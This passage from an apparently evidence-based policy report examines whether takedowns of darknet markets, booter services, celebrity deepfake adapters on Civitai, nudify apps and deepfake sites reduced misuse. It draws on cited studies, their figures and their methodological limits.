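Police tried a different approach in Operation Bayonet in 2017. In early July, the FBI took AlphaBay, the largest market, offline without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa, a rival that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days, during which they switched off the encryption on private messages and collected information such as street addresses. On 20 July they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

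After an ordinary closure, users can agree on another market. After Hansa, they also had to wonder whether the police were running the next one. Carrying a reputation to a new site also became dangerous for dealers. A dealer's reviews are linked to a username and an encryption key, which customers use to recognise the dealer on the new site. Police who had collected records at Hansa could use the same name or key to track the dealer there.

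van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for this effect among 220 dealers who joined Dream Market, which became the largest remaining market, in July and August 2017. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay alone, 8% on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% on Hansa alone. (The text of the paper gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its own counts imply 50%.) The other 40% had no history that the researchers could trace. Arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off after Hansa closed, while the number of dealers with no known past kept rising.

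The researchers think many of these newcomers were established dealers who had abandoned their reputations and started again. The timing supports this, but some were probably new to the trade. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so we would expect fewer of its dealers to arrive whatever the police did. Two thirds of the dealers with a known past kept both their old name and their old key, so most of that group weren't very frightened.

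The study ended about six weeks after Hansa closed, too soon to know whether distrust reduced the drug trade. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) compared Reddit discussions of Bayonet with those of Operation Hyperion, another police action. The discussions suggest that Bayonet had more impact, though people who discuss drug markets in public may not be typical of those who use them.

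Distrust should deter people from using a hosted nudify tool more than from downloading a model. Customers of a hosted tool give the operator a victim's photograph and often their own payment details, all of which would be useful to the police.

### Taking down attack-for-hire services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for around $10 to $20 a month, and customers often use them to disconnect opponents from online games. Like a nudify site, a booter lets people with no technical skill do harm by filling in a web form.

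Researchers can measure this misuse unusually well. They run decoy machines that resemble the badly configured servers booters exploit, and record each attempt to use one in an attack. They also collect the running totals of attacks that many booters publish to attract customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) both used interrupted time series, adjusted for season. The first three rows of the table come from *Booting the Booters*, and the other two from *Assessing the Aftermath*.

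| Action | Change in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 booter domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 booter domains, May 2023 | No clear change | – |

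The HackForums case is the closest to a model hub removing models from its listings. After a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, the forum banned adverts for booters and closed the section where users compared them, but it did not shut down any booter. Attacks stayed below the expected level for longer than after any of the police seizures. Police had arrested several booter operators in the preceding weeks, so the forum's changes may not explain the whole reduction.

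Collier and colleagues found these effects by identifying periods when attacks dropped well below the trend and matching them to known events. This could make some events look more effective than they were, because something else may have caused the drop. Differences between countries make chance a less likely explanation. After the Webstresser seizure, for example, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably because users took revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

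The seizures of December 2018 took seven working booter services offline, including two of the three largest. The third grew to about 60% of the market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of the same operation separately, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned at a new address.

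In December 2022 police seized the sites of 48 booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. That was about half of the booters then operating. Vu and colleagues worked with the police and could see who tried to visit the seized addresses. Twenty-three of the booters never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours and mostly under very similar names, but their new sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized sites.

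The total number of attacks was back to normal within about six weeks, though someone who looked only at those sites would have concluded that the operation had nearly ended the trade. New booters had opened, and two services that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks had survived the seizures. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, so the police may have caused only part of the fall.

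Eleven booters lost their sites in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. All eleven returned, typically within two days. Visits to the sites that had reopened after the earlier seizures dropped by 70% but recovered in two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of users had remained.

British police also tried to reach people before they became customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told young people searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think they worked mainly by putting off new users, many of whom had believed that booters were legal. The effect faded soon after the campaign ended.

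### Why some closures did more than others

Closing several sites at once usually worked better than closing one, for both piracy and booters. But closing more sites did not always work better. The 49 booter seizures of December 2022 had a shorter effect than the 15 of 2018, perhaps because the two biggest services survived or because operators had learned to prepare spare addresses. A ban by several small model hubs would have the same weakness if the largest hub did not join.

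It also matters whether the target is a file or a service that needs upkeep. After the Liberator's publisher took it down, other people could keep it available just by leaving their copies online. A booter needs somebody to rent servers, take payments, answer complaints and find new attack methods when old ones stop working. In slides for their study, Collier and colleagues point out that this work is tedious and low-status, which makes the people who do it a good target for police. Nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 closed for good, and some of their operators went looking for ordinary programming jobs. Operators of hosted deepfake tools do similar work and may give up as readily.

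Casual users are the easiest to stop. About three quarters of the visitors to seized booter sites tried only one of them, which suggests that many did not know where else to go. People who searched for another service, or followed an operator to a new address, were harder to deter the next time. A hub that removes harmful models should therefore expect its first effort to reduce traffic more than later ones. The rise in British attacks after the adverts stopped suggests that new casual users keep arriving, so the control is worth keeping even when later rounds seem to achieve little.

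## What happened when Civitai removed its models of real people?

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not. It had been the main site for sharing adapters of celebrities, so the ban is the closest we have to an experiment on removing harmful fine-tunes from a hub. Two research teams had counted these adapters a few months earlier, and other people later searched for surviving copies.

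### Adapters of real people before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used the site's "person of interest" label instead and counted 33,804 adapters in January 2025, about 15% of all adapters on the site. Both methods would probably miss a model whose uploader disguised its subject.

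Among the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Most of the popular models were of actresses and singers, but one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed adapters for generating their likenesses. A user could download one adapter of an actress and another of a sex act, then combine them at home. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups where people did this and sent each other links to the Civitai pages.

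Demand was spread over many targets. The 100 most popular celebrity models had 1.43 million downloads between them, about a tenth of the total. The other 34,000 or so averaged nearly 400 each. Hugging Face was a minor source at the time. In a narrower search of Stable Diffusion and Flux models, Hawkins and colleagues found 1,884 models of real people on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

Training a new adapter takes little data or computing. Some uploaders had used as few as 20 pictures, and according to one video tutorial, the training takes 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Few home computers have that much, but people can rent a machine that does. Even so, most people who wanted an adapter evidently downloaded someone else's. Only 2,804 accounts had ever uploaded a celebrity model. Half of those had uploaded just one, and one account had uploaded 975.

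### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai's earlier restrictions left the adapters in place. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Civitai prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people. On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned depictions of incest and several fetishes, stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

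The changes did not satisfy the card processor, which dropped the site in May. From 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card*.

On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove everything depicting real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the main reason was that specialist payment companies would not continue talks without the change. It also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against sexual images published without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. The ban covered even harmless fan art of a film character if it showed the actor. Civitai hoped to allow some models of real people again once the industry had agreed on a way to verify consent.

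Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies, not simply in response to a sudden rise in misuse, which makes the ban easier to study. But the ban came in the same week as the new law and the end of card payments. Tensor.Art, a rival hub, also restricted models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. That left Civitai's users with one fewer alternative. Any later fall in misuse could therefore have several causes.

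### The rush to save the files

Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first said that payment companies were pressing it to change its rules. Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their own models, but it seems to have blocked other users sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". On Telegram, another chat service, a prolific maker of deepfakes complained that the removal had affected them. Maiberg still doubted that the ban would slow deepfake makers down for long, because the original uploaders could post their models elsewhere.

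404 Media reported in July 2025 that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Researchers had counted roughly 34,000 around the start of the year, and new uploads could explain most of the difference. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 uploads in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

The archivists put copies on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Some shared a program that transferred models from Civitai in batches. A search of Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find these copies, so the archivists built a separate website where users could look up a model by its old name, old address or hash. The website returned sample pictures and links to the copies.

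Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models, including their hashes. The reporter entered details from the list on the archivists' website and found more than 5,000 of the 50,000 models, about a tenth, on Hugging Face.

The true share of models that survived is almost certainly higher. The reporter could find only copies that the archivists had listed, and the archivists were still adding to their list. The count also left out copies on other hubs, in private chat groups and on people's own computers. In a passage written after the ban, Wagner and Cetinic point out that deleting a model from the site does not remove it from the computers of people who already have it. Users had downloaded the average celebrity model more than 400 times, so most of the 50,000 probably survive on somebody's computer.

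The figure of a tenth also doesn't measure how much people used the saved models. The copies could have met much more than a tenth of the demand if the archivists saved the most popular models first, or almost none of it if few people outside the Discord group knew about the lookup site. Without figures on use, we cannot calculate a displacement rate.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether its rules prohibited the copies. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the content policy. But Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, and think that all the models of real people they found on Hugging Face probably broke it.

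### Copies on eight hubs

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied copying on a larger scale. They searched eight hubs for image models whose makers openly advertised a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. They used 99 search terms, then had a language model classify the results based on the models' descriptions. Two experts checked a sample and found that 90% of the classifications were accurate. By the end of May 2026, the researchers had found 23,947 models, counting each version and each copy separately.

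| Hub | Models found | Labelled as copies from another hub |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 0 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 0 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 0 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 23,947 | 9,760 |

Only 935 of these models, about 4%, were made to depict real people. A model could be in several categories, and about 76% were for sexual or nude images, while 38% copied protected characters or other intellectual property. The study is therefore better evidence about how restricted models spread in general than about celebrity adapters.

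Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models were mirrored across hubs. This is the share of listings that are copies, not the share of original models that have been copied. Most of the copies are on CivArchive, an aggregator that publishes descriptions of models and links to files stored elsewhere, so every listing there is a copy. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 listings (about 9%) were labelled as copies.

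The study also found 997 models that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through CivArchive. They made up 11.99% of CivArchive's listings and about 4% of all the listings in the study. Neither percentage measures how likely a banned model is to survive, because calculating that would require the total number of models Civitai removed, including those that nobody archived.

CivArchive publishes no content rules, so appealing to its policies is unlikely to get a model taken down. But it depends on other companies to store the files. About 69% of its listings had at least one direct download link, and a quarter linked to a file on Hugging Face.

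The researchers followed those links to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face that their keyword search had largely missed. About 80% of the repositories that held these files had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

The same files are much easier to find by looking at who uploaded them. All 3,820 came from 424 accounts, few enough for Hugging Face's staff to review by hand. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they have banned, which would let Hugging Face recognise exact copies even under different names. Removing the files might not work for long, though. Two of the repositories appeared to hold the same 9,982 files, so closing one would have left them available in the other, and anyone who had downloaded the collection could upload it again from a new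 account.

### Did the models migrate?

Wang and colleagues report that many models moved from Civitai to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Of the models that appeared on the eight hubs that month, 62% were on CivArchive, and 79% of those had come from Civitai on that day. Since Civitai had 451 new models in April, these percentages imply that at least 570 models moved that day.

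The timing suggests that somebody reacted to Civitai's April rules by making copies of models, but it doesn't show that developers or users moved to a more tolerant site, as the word "migration" implies. CivArchive collects models in bulk, so one person with a program could have transferred the whole batch, and 24 April may be the day the program ran. Many of the originals may also have stayed on Civitai, since the new rules banned only certain kinds of content.

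Upload figures also give little sign that developers left. The study counted 446 new models on Civitai in May, almost the same as the 451 in April.

However, we can't learn much from that comparison about the ban on models of real people. The ban came on 22 May, after most of the month's uploads, and models of real people were a small part of what the study counted. The researchers also seem to have counted only models that were still online when they collected their data. If so, April's figure leaves out any celebrity adapters that Civitai deleted in May, and the true fall in uploads was larger than five.

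### Paying someone to make an adapter

Until Civitai tightened its rules, users who could not find the adapter they wanted on the site could post a "bounty" offering Buzz as payment to whoever best met their request. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, about 62% of which asked for adapters. They identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but an adapter made for an innocent request can also produce sexual images.

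Payments were low across all kinds of request, averaging $5.30 for non-sexual content and $6.00 for sexual content. Some requesters also paid people outside the site, so the true averages may be higher. A user with no technical skill could still get a custom adapter for a few dollars, so deleting a ready-made one adds little to what the user has to pay if a similar market exists elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues found developers using their model descriptions to send customers to outside payment sites. One developer advertised a service for training adapters and had a shop with more than 3,000 recorded payments, though some of those were for images. A network of 668 models, mostly pornography and copyrighted characters, linked to a list of 914 completed commissions. If a host deletes adapters but leaves such links online, users can more easily replace what it removed.

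Ghosh and colleagues also found weak enforcement on Civitai. Users kept posting requests for depictions of real people after the site prohibited such requests in August 2024, and some were still online when the researchers wrote their paper, published in January 2026. An old request left online is less serious than a new one that someone fulfils, but Civitai had still not removed all the prohibited requests months after the wider ban.

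### What users lost and what they kept

Before the ban, someone could search Civitai for an actress's name, compare sample pictures and download a popular adapter within minutes. Afterwards, the main obstacle was finding out that an archive existed, since the lookup site restored the names and sample pictures.

That obstacle may have stopped many casual users of celebrity adapters, if they give up as easily as casual booter customers seem to have. But people in deepfake groups on Telegram could ask each other for a link.

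Uploaders probably cared less about losing payments on Civitai than about losing an audience. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents for each of the 34,439 models. Some uploaders earned more through bounties or outside shops, but most can't have been uploading for the tips. Civitai had also ranked the leading creators of celebrity models on a public leaderboard, and uploaders get no such recognition for an anonymous file named "Test model". The ban may therefore have reduced the supply of new adapters more than it reduced access to old ones.

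The ban did little to stop people who trained their own adapters. They could still download the base models, and Civitai still hosted thousands of sexual adapters in 2026. Private individuals probably gained less protection than celebrities, because even before the ban, someone who wanted fake nudes of a classmate would rarely have found a ready-made adapter of her. They would have had to train one, pay for one or use a hosted image editor.

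Companies that run image models for customers could also restore some of the convenience that Civitai's users lost. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the restricted models to listings at two such companies, and 1,517 of those came from CivArchive. If these companies accept archived adapters of real people, users no longer have to download the file or install anything.

The ban probably reduced casual use for a while, but the evidence is weak. It consists mainly of one deepfake maker's complaint, the archivists' failure to save many models, and what we know about casual users of other services. The evidence that the files survived is much stronger.

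### The missing figures

None of these studies provides either kind of data needed to estimate the net effect. Researchers would need monthly downloads of adapters of real people on every major hub, before and after May 2025, and some measure of how many sexual deepfakes people made with those adapters.

The download counts in the eight-hub study can't supply the missing evidence. Models on CivArchive averaged 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai, but CivArchive mostly links to files on other sites. Its figures therefore probably include downloads from those sites, some of them from before anyone archived the model.

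Hugging Face could partly answer this question by searching for exact copies of the deleted models, using the hashes in Wagner and Cetinic's list, and publishing their monthly download counts. Researchers could compare those counts with the same models' earlier downloads on Civitai, using unrelated adapters to account for general trends. The search would miss altered copies, since even a slight change to a file changes its hash. It would also miss people who saved an adapter before the ban and still use it.

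## What happened when AI apps were removed and deepfake sites closed?

People who don't know how to run an image model can't use an adapter, but they can use apps and hosted tools, which only require them to upload a photograph and press a button. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 nudify websites, some charging as little as $1 an image. Together the sites had over 40 million unique visitors a month, though that total probably double-counts people who visited more than one site.

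The operators of these tools can refuse requests to undress people, as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT do, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). An operator can also change the rules for everyone at once. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. By April, Grok's own apps blocked attempts to undress women, according to tests in the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*.

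### Image editors on Hugging Face

As well as files, Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model without installing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed any check on the finished picture, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The researchers also tested the models behind nine of the most prominent image editors. They gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and one plain sentence requesting that she be made topless, and seven of the nine produced the image.

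To find out what people ask for, the researchers put their own image editors on the site. These looked ordinary but returned only an error message, and the researchers saved each request. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% (about 789) were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a child. Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of all requests, so a ban on models of celebrities would have done little to protect most of the people in these photographs. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real.

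These figures have some weaknesses. The language model that read the tools' code could have missed safeguards inside the image model itself. Another language model sorted the requests and could have misclassified some, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. To protect privacy, they kept no record of who sent each request, so one person could account for dozens. The editors never worked, so users had a reason to reword failed requests and send them again.

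Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their editors for sexual use. That lower bound is reasonable for tools that do advertise it, but less so for ordinary image editors. Someone who wants to remove a background can use Gemini or ChatGPT, but someone those services refuse has a reason to try an unknown tool, so some of these requests may be misuse displaced from those services.

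Hugging Face admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole site. Senator Maggie Hassan cited this response, which WIRED magazine had reported, in a letter of 30 July from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked the company how many such tools it had found and removed.

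The technical objection has some force, since each Space runs its own author's code and one filter might not fit them all. But a host doesn't have to read every request to find tools that make fake nude images of people. In a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images. Hugging Face, whose content policy already prohibited these images, could run a similar test before it lists an image editor.

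### Nudify apps in the app stores

Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their stores, and Google explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people. In January 2026, the American watchdog Tech Transparency Project nevertheless identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing (*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*). There were 64 different apps in total, 38 of them in both stores. After the group gave the companies its list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31, more than half of the listed apps in each store.

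In the spring the group searched both stores for seven terms, such as "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. Of the apps it found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress women. Both stores also ran adverts for such apps, and Apple's search box suggested terms that led to nine of the apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. As with Hugging Face's celebrity models, a few obvious searches would have found many of these apps, so the stores could have acted without waiting for a list.

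The two investigations used different methods, so their totals can't show whether the number of nudify apps rose or fell. Repeat tests are more informative. The apps DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart produced nudes in January but not when retested, though they still put women in bikinis. If an operator filters requests on its own servers, the change also restricts people who already have the app. Removing an app from a store may not stop them, because installed copies can keep working. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) confirmed in October that installed copies still worked on its test phones.

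South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads has the same limitation. In February 2025 the country suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot because of privacy concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. A fall in downloads would therefore overstate any fall in use. DeepSeek is also a general chatbot, so even an accurate count of its users would be weak evidence about misuse.

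When an app relies on another company's model, that company can also refuse requests. One app in the spring tests, Uncensored AI, produced a nude using xAI's technology, even though xAI's own Grok app would not. The developer of Uncensored AI claimed to be surprised, tightened the settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating. If xAI had applied the same limits to outside developers as to its own users, the store would not have had to find the app.

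Many of the apps have an innocent main purpose, which makes a complete ban harder. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make deepfake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

That summer, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, put more pressure on the stores by demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*, 2026). Apple took down several (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had easily found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same search terms no longer brought them up in June.

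That made the apps harder to find, but some remained in the stores. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's test accounts, set up for a 13-year-old boy, could access 135 apps that could digitally undress people. The group put total downloads of these apps at 5.5 billion, but that figure doesn't measure abuse, because most of the downloads must have come from people who installed popular apps for other reasons.

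Some developers also hid what their apps did. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reports that in November researchers exposed a network of over 400 apps and websites that looked like ordinary tools and revealed a deepfake generator only after installation. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). A reviewer who sees only the innocent version will approve such an app, so stores also need to test apps after release. An operator that also runs websites can keep serving customers after a store removes its apps.

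The January and April investigations did not track what users did after the apps disappeared. Some may have lost interest, and others may have gone to a website.

### Visits to nudify websites

Websites have also lost lawsuits and suppliers, but total traffic has held up. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). One of the best known, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

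These figures suggest that users moved between sites. Clothoff gained about a million visits, while the ten sites as a group gained about 400,000. If Clothoff was one of the ten, the other nine together lost roughly 600,000. The comparison is rough because the two starting periods differ slightly.

San Francisco City Attorney Chiu has sued the operators of 22 nudify sites. In Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, he said that 11 of the sites he first pursued had shut down, "at least in California". A site that only blocks Californians can still serve everyone else. The steady total traffic is weak evidence that the lawsuits failed without a comparison with similar sites that Chiu did not pursue, because traffic might otherwise have grown much faster.

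Traffic sources give some idea of what other controls could achieve. For the ten busiest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list, 52% of visits were direct, so most of those visitors probably already knew the address. Search engines supplied 25% of visits, links from other sites 16%, and social media and display adverts about 6% together. Removing the sites from search results would therefore directly affect at most a quarter of visits, but perhaps a larger share of first visits, which matter more for casual users.

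Payment companies have less influence over the sites than the checkout pages suggest, because many sites show the logos of mainstream payment services but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Most Telegram bots that make fake nudes accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the stores could still earn money from nudify tools after removing every nudify app.

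### The MrDeepfakes closure

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. It closed on 5 May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" permanently withdrew. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. It is unclear whether the vote led the provider to drop the site.

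Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single shock because the two events were too close together to separate. They studied three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. Website A is a large pornography forum with a section for deepfakes, and Website B is a site where users label the pornographic pictures they post. The researchers withheld both names to avoid sending the sites visitors. The third was 4chan, where they studied a board for requesting sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends.

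For each section, the researchers built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections. They then repeated the calculation for each of those sections, as if the shock had hit it instead, and ranked the sections by how far activity departed from the estimate after the shock compared with before it. The p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections ranked.

| Section | What the researchers counted each week | Average difference from the estimate | Rank | p-value |
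|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
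| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

A contributor counts as newly active when they post after two months without posting. The increase was large on Website A, whose deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study. On 4chan, the increase was about a third of the average, and for AI-generated posts on Website B it was about a tenth. The 4chan result did not meet the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but 0.100 was the lowest p-value possible with only ten boards to rank. The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were not statistically significant.

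Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly displaced activity to other sites and did not reduce it overall.

### Did the closure cause the increase?

The increase looks too large for displacement alone to explain. Earlier research cited in the paper found that MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over its seven years, or about 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. It also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors above the estimate over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. Some people could be counted twice if they stopped posting and came back, and MrDeepfakes may have been unusually busy near the end. Some of its viewers may have started posting elsewhere. Even so, much of the growth probably came from people who had never posted on MrDeepfakes.

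The timing also raises doubts. Activity on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March and was clearly higher by mid-April, before both the vote and the closure. The researchers repeated the analysis from 16 March, a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, and found almost the same increase, 762.7 posts a week. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. The second analysis confirms that posting rose but can't show why.

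Better AI tools are another possible cause. In early 2025, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, a video model that makers of sexual content soon adopted. A better generator makes deepfakes easier to produce but has little effect on sections for ordinary photographs, so the synthetic control would not remove its influence. A study could partly address this by measuring deepfake activity on sites that former MrDeepfakes users were unlikely to join, perhaps because the sites are in another language.

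The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also have affected Website A's comparison sections, because it covers real images as well as fake ones. In several of those sections, users share material from paid accounts on sites such as OnlyFans. If the Act made people more cautious about posting real images without consent, the estimated baseline for deepfakes would be too low and the increase would look too large.

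On Website B, posts increased under the "AI-generated" label, which is the least specific to deepfakes because such pictures may show an invented person. The number of posts labelled "Fakes", which is for images altered to look like someone else, did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that users may have started to avoid the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels. Either way, the results for Website B are weak evidence that deepfakes of real people increased. The 4chan result has a separate problem, because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and the shock came just as its users were returning.

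Enforcement was also minimal. The researchers found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down during the study. Website A appears to ignore removal requests. Website B seems to honour them, and lists over 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. Posts on 4chan usually disappear before anyone could process a request. The American authorities made their first domain seizure under the Act in June 2026, more than eight months after the study ended. They seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfakes, and French police arrested someone in Nice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. An arrest may deter site operators more than the passage of a law does, but the study ended too early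 to test this.

The study shows that a new law and the loss of a major site did not produce a lasting fall in deepfake activity on the surviving sites. On Website A, the clearest case, posting rose well above the level expected from the rest of the forum. This is good evidence against the idea that closing one site will scare users away from the others. The study does not estimate total misuse, however. The researchers did not measure how much posting stopped when MrDeepfakes closed, so the share that moved to other sites is unknown, and they had no data on private groups or on deepfakes that people made but never posted.

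### Video deepfakes and the choices of developers

Kamachee and colleagues look earlier in the supply chain, at the companies that release models and the hubs that distribute them. They argue that a few companies could make video deepfakes much harder to produce. In October 2025 they identified ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted how often each appeared in searches of online communities. Alibaba's Wan 2 models made up 40% of the results on Reddit forums for sexual AI content, compared with 16% on general AI forums. On Civitai they accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, which means that much of their use for sexual content reflects their general popularity.

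Few of the ten developers had reported any protection against this use. None described further training to make its model resist sexual use, or releasing the model in stages to watch for abuse. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one brief reply. The developers may have taken unpublished precautions, but outsiders can't judge those.

The best evidence that a developer's choice matters comes from an earlier image model, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on web images that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models on Civitai that were based on version 1 and tagged as sexual, but only 186 based on version 2. This roughly 200-fold difference exaggerates the direct effect of filtering, because people made far fewer models of any kind from version 2. Version 1 had 49 sexual models for every 100 non-sexual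 ones, while version 2 had 20.

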